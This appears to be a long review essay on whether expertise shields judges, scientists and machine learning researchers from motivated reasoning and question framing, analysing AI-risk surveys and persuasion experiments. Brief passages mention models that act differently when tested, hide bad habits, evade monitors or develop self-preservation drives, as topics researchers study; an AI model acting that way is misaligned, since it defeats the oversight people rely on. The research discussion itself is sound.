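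Stagnaro and colleagues tested the idea by including people's prior beliefs in their analysis. Prior beliefs made a 6-point difference to accuracy, and politics still made an 8-point difference. So politics seems to have some effect of its own, though part of those 8 points could come from beliefs that the survey failed to capture.

### Judges and lawyers reading statutes

These participants were all members of the public, and being good with numbers doesn't make someone an expert on crime. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues did study experts, giving the water-container case to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers and 284 law students, as well as 800 members of the public.

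Everyone also ruled on a second case. A police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, warning it that a job applicant secretly belonged to a group on the other side of the abortion debate. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" violated it, and the question was whether the officer had to know that the law existed. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other. Neither the centre's position nor the identity of the people who left the water had any bearing on what the statutes meant.

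The table shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, averaged over the two cases.

| Group | Effect of values | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 12 points | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | −5 points | −17 to 7 |

The judges' result is persuasive because the effect on the public was 27 points larger than the effect on judges, and even the low end of the confidence interval for that difference is 13 points. The evidence about lawyers is weaker, since it is consistent with an effect of up to 16 points. The students' result is consistent with no effect and with one as large as the public's.

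Judges and lawyers showed no such resistance outside the law. Their values divided them over the risks of climate change and legalising marijuana, and there was no sign that legal training or experience as a judge reduced the division. The results suggest that training protects professionals when they use their professional skills but doesn't make them impartial in general.

General reasoning ability probably doesn't explain the judges' resistance. Kahan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges score well above average on the cognitive reflection test. If that ability were enough to produce the resistance, judges should also have been less divided over climate change.

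The researchers attribute this to pattern recognition. They draw on Howard Margolis, who argued that experts learn from long practice which features of a problem matter, and on the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who called this ability "situation sense" in lawyers. A judge who sees the water-container case as a question about the meaning of "debris" pays little attention to who left the containers.

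The profession's broad agreement on the answers may matter just as much. Clear majorities of judges and lawyers held that the officer had broken the law and that the people who left the water had not. In the police case, between 82% and 95% of lawyers found a violation in each version, whatever their values. When nearly everyone trained in a field gives the same answer, differences in values can have little effect on it. The study can't show whether training would protect experts equally well on a question that divides their profession.

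In a study that Kahan and colleagues discuss, Redding and Reppucci found that judges' politics did not affect whether they admitted evidence about the death penalty as a deterrent, but did tend to predict whether they thought the penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues reply that the constitutional question calls for a moral judgment, so a judge who draws on her values there is doing her job. That defence is reasonable, but it means that any protection expertise gives against political influence covers only part of a judge's work.

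The finding may also apply to only one kind of bias, since other judges did respond to wording about gains and losses. The judges in this study were volunteers who knew it concerned legal reasoning, which may have reminded them to be neutral.

### Scientists' beliefs and employers

Kahan and colleagues argue that their results give some reason to doubt that values distort climate scientists' work, because those scientists also use trained judgment on problems in their own field. They add that studying the scientists themselves would provide better evidence.

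In 1993 Jonathan Koehler reported an "agreement effect" among scientists, who judged the same kind of research to be of higher quality when its results agreed with what they already believed. Experts may therefore treat evidence unequally even in their own field. As with the gun-ban table, though, this may not involve a motive. A study that contradicts a well-established result is more likely to contain a mistake, so it makes sense to examine it more critically. But when a field has two camps, each will find the other's studies weaker, and new evidence will do less to bring them together than it should.

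Employers may also affect how experts judge risk. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic found in 1992 that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities and government did. This fits the idea that people come to believe what suits their employer. But toxicologists who were already less worried about chemicals may have been more willing to work for chemical companies, and people in different jobs also see different evidence. To separate these explanations, a study would have to follow the same scientists before and after they changed jobs.

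### Is AI risk part of a machine learning researcher's craft?

The result for judges might carry over to AI researchers because many arguments about AI risk depend on technical facts that researchers can study. These include whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, whether a training method removes a bad habit or only hides it, and how often a monitor misses an attempt to evade it. Researchers know how experiments on these questions go wrong, and they share standards for judging them. If the result does carry over, researchers who disagree about the future of AI should still largely agree on what one of these experiments shows.

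Estimating the probability of human extinction is a different kind of judgment, which also depends on how governments, companies and armies will act and on systems that nobody has built. Margolis argues that experts sharpen their pattern recognition by reviewing their successes and failures, but researchers can't do this for catastrophes. AI experts also agree far less than the judges about the right answer, since some consider catastrophe a serious possibility and others dismiss it.

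I think technical questions fall within AI researchers' professional expertise, but estimating the overall probability of harm from AI mostly falls outside it. A researcher making that estimate is more like a judge giving her opinion on climate change than a judge interpreting a statute. Her technical knowledge helps with parts of the estimate, but there is little reason to expect it to keep her wishes or loyalties from biasing the estimate as a whole.

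### Do AI researchers have a motive?

Judging a question outside their expertise matters here only if researchers have a reason to prefer one answer. Many have an interest in thinking the risk is low. They earn their living by building AI systems, some own shares in the companies that sell them, and few people like to believe that their work endangers others. Researchers who work on AI safety have an interest in the opposite conclusion, because their funding and standing depend partly on the risk being serious.

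Group loyalty could also push in either direction. The argument about climate opinions applies quite well here, because one researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe hardly changes that chance but may change how her colleagues treat her.

There are also reasons to expect researchers' motives for biased reasoning to be weak. Kahan and colleagues stress in the 2017 paper that very few factual questions become symbols of group identity. Americans are not divided over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for instance. AI risk may have become such a symbol for the most vocal people on each side but not for an ordinary researcher who rarely discusses it. Unlike members of the public, some researchers also make decisions that affect the risk, which gives them a practical reason to get the answer right.

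An employer's interests can be unclear as well. A company may want its staff to believe that its products are safe, but warning that a product could be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. People also choose their employers, so someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may refuse to join a leading company, or may join in the hope of making its systems safer. A survey that found different risk estimates at companies and universities would not show which of these factors caused the difference.

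None of the experiments in this section tested AI researchers. The gun-ban table would be easy to adapt for them, with rows for models trained with and without a safety method and columns for whether the models tried to evade a monitor. But researchers work with tables like this every day, and if nearly all of them got it right, the experiment could not measure bias.

In a more informative experiment, researchers would read a longer study with a debatable method, with the findings reversed for half of them, and rate the method. They could also report how much the study changed their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If technical training protects against motivated reasoning only when researchers judge methods, those who fear AI and those who don't should roughly agree about the method but move further apart in their estimates.

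## How far does question wording move machine learning researchers' own risk estimates?

The wording of a question can shift machine learning researchers' forecasts of AI progress by decades. It seems to have much less effect on their estimates of the chance of human extinction, although the versions of that question have so far been very similar. Most of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The survey doesn't include laypeople, so it can show that researchers respond to framing but not whether they respond less than other people do.

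### How the survey varies its questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 wave of the survey. The researchers invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the about 18,500 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The results appeared in a journal in October 2025.

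The survey software chose at random which version of a question each person saw. On questions about timing, half of the respondents gave years and half gave probabilities, and each person kept the same format throughout. On extinction, about half answered a general question and about a quarter answered each of two variants. Because the assignment was random, any gap in answers too large to be chance was caused by the difference between versions.

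The low response rate doesn't invalidate these comparisons, because the people who saw each version came from the same pool of volunteers. But it limits how far the results apply to leading researchers. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.

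### A year or a probability

The cleanest test concerns HLMI, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One group of 875 researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Another 837 estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

A researcher with a settled forecast could use it to give either the probability of HLMI by a fixed year or the year by which HLMI reaches a fixed probability, so the two versions are close to equivalence framing. Yet Grace and colleagues found that researchers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Asking about fixed years also led to later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 waves.

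It helps to turn this gap into percentage points. Suppose, as a simplification, that HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. The second group's forecast then implies that the chance within 17 years is

1 − 0.5^(17/34) = about 29%

That chance is 50% in the first group's forecast, so the question format changes the estimate by about 21 percentage points. The published forecast for the whole sample, which combines both formats, is 24 years, or 2047.

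Part of the gap may come from the analysis. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Someone who gave HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 30% within 40 never named a year for 50%, so the researchers had to take that year from the curve. But they describe the later forecasts as systematic across their timing questions, most of which were about tasks that respondents expected within ten years. Those estimates depend less on the fitted curves, so I doubt that the curves explain the whole effect.

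Skill with numbers evidently didn't remove the framing effect. Machine learning researchers work with probability distributions, but each respondent saw only one format and so had nothing to compare their answer with. About 200 also made a basic error, giving a milestone a lower chance of happening by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The survey team discarded those answers.

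A forecast of when HLMI will arrive is one input to an estimate of harm, because someone who expects it in 17 years will think there is less time to make it safe than someone who expects it in 34.

### Tasks or occupations

The survey's largest gap is between its forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and "full automation of labor". HLMI is the point at which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation is the point at which they could do so for every occupation. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 but full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations.

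Grace and colleagues say that if the two questions refer to the same event, the gap looks like a framing effect, but they hesitate to call it one for three reasons. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, respondents also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

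That last step could easily push the forecast later. Someone who has just thought about which job will be hardest to automate has a particular obstacle in mind, while someone asked about "every task" may picture a typical task. In the first section's terms, this is closer to emphasis framing, because one version of the question brings in a consideration that the other leaves out. Thinking about the hardest job could even improve the forecast, since full automation depends on the last job to be automated.

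The gap also appears in the latest survey wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the analysis covered 1,580 researchers, whose forecasts put full automation 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap | Wait for full automation divided by wait for HLMI |
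|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation has shrunk by some years since 2022, but only because researchers now expect both events sooner. In each of the last three waves, full automation was roughly four times as far away as HLMI. The survey team still can't fully explain the difference, but Portfolio reports that they think the definitions and the way they ask the questions may contribute. The article doesn't give separate HLMI forecasts for the two timing formats, so it's unclear whether the gap between 17 and 34 years has persisted.

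### Four questions about catastrophe

Everyone in the 2023 wave answered a question about the long-run effects of HLMI, assuming that it will exist. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person answered one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives the exact wordings in *FAQ* (2025), a page she wrote to answer the survey's critics.

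| Question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians hide most of the variation because people give round numbers. If many researchers answer 5% and many others answer 10%, the median stays at 5% as long as fewer than half answer 10% or more. That share can rise from 38% to 47% without changing the median, but a further rise to 51% doubles the median to 10%. So three medians of 5% don't rule out an effect of wording, and a median of 10% could result from a small one.

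The same problem affects comparisons over time. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the December 2024 wave, but across all three versions, the share of people giving at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the median for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI stayed at 5% while the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

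Extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so researchers should rate it no more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance when asked about loss of control, compared with 47% when asked about AI advances overall. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine, but chance could also explain the 4-point difference, which has a standard error of about 2.4 points (*p* = about 0.09).

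The 100-year version produced a somewhat clearer difference of 6 points (*p* ≈ 0.01), but this one is reasonable, because a researcher who thinks AI could destroy humanity in 150 years should give a lower figure for the next 100.

Respondents gave lower figures on the HLMI question than on the questions about extinction or disempowerment alone, even though the HLMI question assumes that HLMI will exist and covers any extremely bad outcome. One possible reason is that the HLMI question made them divide 100% among five outcomes, which reminded them of the good ones, whereas the extinction questions mentioned only a disaster.

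All of these differences are small. A rise from 47% to 51% is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1, compared with the 0.52 that Kühberger gives for framing in risky decisions. The differences are also small compared with the disagreement among researchers. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 wave, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

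In that wave, the mean was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% for all three versions combined. This could mean either that the wording made almost no difference or that the loss-of-control version raised estimates while the 100-year version lowered them, as in 2023.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also tested a mild emphasis frame. They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and described that research with several examples. Half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI systems, which made no difference to their answers.

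### Percentages or odds

The three extinction questions differ by a few words, but respondents answer all of them with a percentage. Responses to the timing questions suggest that the answer format may matter more than those few words. An experiment on lay people by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert and public forecasts, suggests the same.

Grace and colleagues report that college graduates in a 2023 study gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. According to Grace, the lower estimates came from people who were given examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked to answer in the form "1 in X". A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million, a change of about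 5 percentage points but about 14 in log-odds.

This version changed both the answer format and the information respondents saw. Asking for "1 in 20" instead of "5%" is equivalence framing. Mentioning lightning adds information, because it shows people what a tiny risk looks like and suggests that the answer might belong in the same range. It's impossible to say how much of the fall came from the format without a version that asks for odds but gives no examples.

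Grace and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers' knowledge of AI and quantitative training may protect them from the effects of question wording. This is plausible, since someone who often works with very small probabilities shouldn't need an example like lightning to think of them. But it is a conjecture, and accountants' numeracy did not protect them from the framing effect in the disease problem.

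Grace gives several other reasons to trust the researchers' percentages. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels she should enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers were confused attempts to express a minuscule chance. Researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk have probably come across examples of rare events, so if such examples drastically lowered people's estimates, these researchers should give lower figures than the others, but their figures are similar or slightly higher.

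The first two arguments are good replies to the idea that researchers round up a tiny number, but they don't address the worry that many researchers have no number in mind until someone asks. A person who makes up an estimate on the spot may take her sense of scale from the question, and a percentage box suggests a figure between 1 and 100. The third argument is weaker because worried people are more likely to think about the subject in the first place, which would raise that group's estimates whatever examples they had seen.

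Grace also rightly points out that the result is extreme, that she knows of only one study that has found it, and that the lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. But if a change of format can move educated lay people's estimates this far, similar answers to three questions that all ask for percentages are weak evidence that researchers' estimates are stable. Asking a random half of the researchers for odds, with and without the examples, would test this.

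### Seniority and prior thought

The survey also records how long people have worked in AI and how much they have thought about its effects. These data could show whether framing effects shrink with seniority or familiarity with the topic, but the published analyses compare how high people's estimates are, not how much wording changes them.

Seniority makes little difference to the estimates. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field. Neither citations nor time in the field significantly affected forecasts of when HLMI will arrive.

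Familiarity makes little difference either. Among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance they gave of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", it was 9%. The 5% figure is good evidence for Grace's argument that people with a special interest in AI risk don't account for the survey's results.

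But two groups can give similar estimates and still differ in how they respond to wording. In a made-up example, newcomers say 2% under one wording and 8% under another, while people who have thought about the subject for years say 4% and 6%. Both groups average 5%, but the change in wording shifts newcomers' estimates by six percentage points and the other group's by two.

One table in the paper has figures that seem to show a much larger effect of familiarity but can't be right. In that table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Another table gives a median of 5% for the people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Also, for the whole sample to reach its reported 38%, only about 3% of everyone else could have answered above 10%.

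The most likely explanation is that someone swapped two cells, since the table also shows 41% of the people who had thought more giving *extremely good* outcomes more than a 10% chance. Swapping the two numbers back removes both contradictions. The real comparison is then probably between 41% and 34%, a modest difference in the same direction.

The paper's appendix on demographics doesn't divide the 17-year and 34-year forecasts by seniority, citations or prior thought. Dividing them by citations would reveal little, because the published comparison of HLMI forecasts by citation count covers only 229 people. Splitting them into more and less cited halves, and again by question format, leaves about 57 in each group. To reach statistical significance, the framing effects in the two halves would have to differ by a *d* of about 0.5, which is about as large as the framing effect itself in a typical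 study.

Comparing respondents by how much they had previously thought about AI is more promising. If those who answered the HLMI question matched the full sample in this respect, about 390 had thought little about AI and 700 had thought a lot. That is enough to detect a difference in *d* of about 0.25, so the test could show whether familiarity halves a framing effect of ordinary size. It might not need a new survey, because the anonymised data are public, and AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 wave with open code in December 2024.

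### Experts and the public on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has put identical questions about AI to experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It didn't randomly vary the wording, but two of the questions address the same trend in different ways, much as the two HLMI formats do.

Both questions concern the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks this figure, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. One question asked how long the tasks would be by the end of 2026, and the other asked when they would reach eight hours. The first two columns below show the median answers from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The last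 column shows when the tasks would reach eight hours if growth continued at the exponential rate implied by each group's answer to the first question.

| Group | Task length by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches eight hours | Year implied by the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | About the end of 2027 |

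For example, the public expected the figure to double from 1.5 to 3 hours in a little over eight months. At that pace, reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, or about a year. The public's median answer was about nine years later than this pace implies, while the gap was roughly three years for the experts and one year for the superforecasters.

This fits the idea that question wording affects knowledgeable people less, but there are other explanations. People may expect progress to slow, and the public could have good reasons to expect a sharper slowdown than experts do. The medians may also come from different people on each question. The superforecasters, who specialize in forecasting rather than AI, gave the most closely matching answers. If this is because they resist framing, practice at forecasting may protect people more than technical expertise does.

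*Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the first results from the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), says that the average expert gives a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader objected in 2025 that the summary misreported what the experts had answered. If the objection is correct, the published percentages mislead readers about the experts' views, but this wouldn't show that question wording had changed any expert's answer.

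### Is extinction the right thing to ask about?

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that choosing to ask about extinction gives a misleading picture, however carefully the survey varies its wording. They object to the survey's "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing", which they say reveals little about the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views. They also note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk.

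A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

This is consistent with the finding that nearly half of researchers give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, because a person can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry most about something that is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately, so a broader category of fears about powerful AI could have reached about 10%, roughly level with malicious use.

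The two surveys' results agree more closely when their questions cover similar topics. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 wave of the Expert Survey, 83% of researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% and 43% said the same about two scenarios in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals. When either team asks researchers what concerns them, everyday harms rank above runaway AI, but extinction becomes the most prominent result when researchers are asked how probable it is.

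I think the London team is right that an extinction probability quoted alone gives a distorted idea of what concerns AI researchers. But their own question is biased in the other direction, because asking for one main worry hides every risk that a person ranks second, however serious she thinks it is.

Another complaint is that the survey inflates the risk because unconcerned researchers decline to take part or drop out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the general charge of exaggeration in its headline. Grace replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. This is a convincing reply about people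 who drop out, although some fairly large biases would also leave the median at 5%. It can't rule out bias from the 85% who never responded.

Grace also argues that her survey has the better response rate, at 15% compared with 4% for the London team, who report 7.6%. Both London figures are correct. Of the 99,516 people the team invited, 7.6% started the survey and 4.3% ended up in the final data. The fair comparisons are therefore 15% with 7.6% for people who started, and 14% with about 4% for people who finished and gave usable answers. The Expert Survey does better on both, probably in part because it paid people $50 and the London team paid nothing.

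Grace accepts that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent across framings and shouldn't count as reliable forecasts. She defends asking for them because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and even rough guesses can show that this is false. Her defence holds up against the framing effects in her own data, since a large part of the field takes the possibility seriously whether the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is 38% or 51%. The framing effects matter much more to anyone who uses the 5% to calculate expected harm, or who plans around HLMI arriving in 2047.

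## Do experts change their minds less than newcomers when given AI risk arguments?

In one small study, people who already knew the arguments about AI risk raised their estimates less than newcomers did after a public talk. In an experiment on AI experts, short readings had no detectable effect, but the sample was too small to show that experts are hard to persuade.

Both studies provide only indirect evidence about framing. A talk about human extinction gives its audience reasons, so a change in a listener's estimate is mostly a persuasion effect. Part of the change may come from what the speaker chose to stress, as with an emphasis frame, and neither study can separate the two effects. A large shift is therefore not a sign of bias, and a small one may only mean the listener had already heard the argument.

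### Four readings for AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% took part. To count as experts, they needed only one year of work in machine learning or one published paper. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

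Participants first rated how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey software then gave each of them one of four short readings at random:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of making AI systems pursue human aims
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning about technology that deals mostly with fields other than AI
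- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional account of the near future
- a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk

Only 87 people got past the reading, and they then rated the nine statements again. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the readings. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

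Two of the four texts made an effect harder to find. Joy's essay says little about AI, and the WIRED article is about the misuse of AI, so it may have raised some readers' concern. The readings also took less than five minutes, which is little time to change the mind of someone who works in the field.

Some participants raised technical objections to the readings. When Field asked what they found implausible, one complained that the text extrapolated from a graph, and said that extrapolating Moore's law the same way would eventually give transistors smaller than physics allows. A lay reader might not have thought of that objection. But Field had asked for objections, so these comments don't show that the readers rejected the rest of the text.

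### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

Field thinks the readings had so little effect because experts hold one of two stable worldviews. People in the "controllable tool" camp think of future AI as software that its owners can switch off, while people in the "uncontrollable agent" camp expect advanced systems to develop their own aims, including self-preservation. The table gives the share of all participants who agreed with five of the statements before the reading, and the average rating in each profession (5 means strong agreement).

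| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

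People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. But the camps overlap. If 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think people overstate those risks, at least 20% must hold both views. The safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since all nine averages are multiples of one-seventh to two decimal places.

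Field also asked how well participants knew several technical terms. All were familiar with machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The paper's abstract contradicts this figure by stating that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% seems to be the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 58% were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, and 33% were unfamiliar with the alignment problem itself.

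Technical expertise does not guarantee familiarity with arguments about AI risk. Most of these people could build a machine learning system, but many could not have explained one of the main reasons others fear such systems.

People who knew AI safety terms were more worried about AI. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was modest (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

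Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It is equally possible that worried people read more about the subject, or that a handful of safety researchers, who learn these terms for their job, account for much of the correlation. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, explaining the arguments to sceptics should change their minds. The experiment came close to testing this, and its null result seems to count against Field's suggestion, but that depends on what size of effect the experiment could have detected.

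### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

When an experiment compares two groups of *n* people, the gap between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in standard deviations. The gap has to be about 1.96 standard errors wide to count as significant at the usual 5% level. A true effect of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time, because chance shrinks the observed gap as often as it widens it. For an 80% chance of success, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total:

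smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

With 87 people split among four readings, each group has about 22, so the smallest detectable difference between two groups is 2.8 × √(2/22), or about 0.84 standard deviations. That is larger than the effect of wording in a typical replication of the disease problem.

Field could detect a smaller difference by adjusting for people's earlier answers, since most people give similar ratings twice in a row. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, this adjustment multiplies the detectable difference by √(1 − *r*²). A correlation of 0.8 seems a reasonable guess for the same question asked a few minutes apart, and it would reduce the detectable difference to 0.84 × 0.6, or about 0.5.

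Ratings of whether people overstate catastrophic risks had a standard deviation of 1.19, so half a standard deviation is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. To change ratings by that much more than the control did, a reading would have had to move about 13 of its 22 readers a full step, such as from "neutral" to "disagree". Combining the three warnings into one group of 65 lowers the detectable difference only to about 0.4 standard deviations.

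Research on the public gives an idea of what to expect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI threatening humanity, with short lead texts, and a control group saw none. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the third study, a ten-point version of the question gave weaker results that were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the headlines made people care less about AI's immediate harms.

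If those answers varied about as much as the answers in Field's survey, the effect was about 0.23 standard deviations. If experts responded to the readings as strongly as the public responded to the headlines, an experiment of Field's size would have missed the effect about three times out of four, even with the experts' earlier answers as a baseline. So the null result rules out a very large change in experts' views, but it isn't evidence that experts change their minds less than other people do.

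The experiment also could not easily show whether familiar experts moved less than unfamiliar ones. Splitting each group of 22 in half would leave 11 people per cell, and the test could then detect a difference between the effects in the two halves only if it were about a full standard deviation. An average over all readers would also hide any tendency for the two camps to move in opposite directions, as people with opposing values did in the water-container experiment.

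### A talk about extinction at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a clearer pattern in a survey of people who attended a book event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for the next 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

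About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after. They estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints to calculate averages.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table groups the audience by how much they said they had already heard or read about the arguments, and omits the one person who had heard nothing.

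| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The more familiar people were with the arguments, the less they raised their estimates (rank correlation −0.38, *p* < 0.001). Before the event, familiarity was not significantly associated with their estimates. Since the groups started near 50%, newcomers moved further in log-odds as well as in percentage points.

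Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between shifts in estimates and shifts in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but an hour of fluent discussion can make listeners surer of their answers without giving them better grounds for those answers.

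Because there was no control group, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to an author who expects catastrophe, even though the poll was anonymous. If newcomers feel this social pressure more, it could also explain the pattern across groups. Answering the question a second time is a less likely explanation, since nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them.

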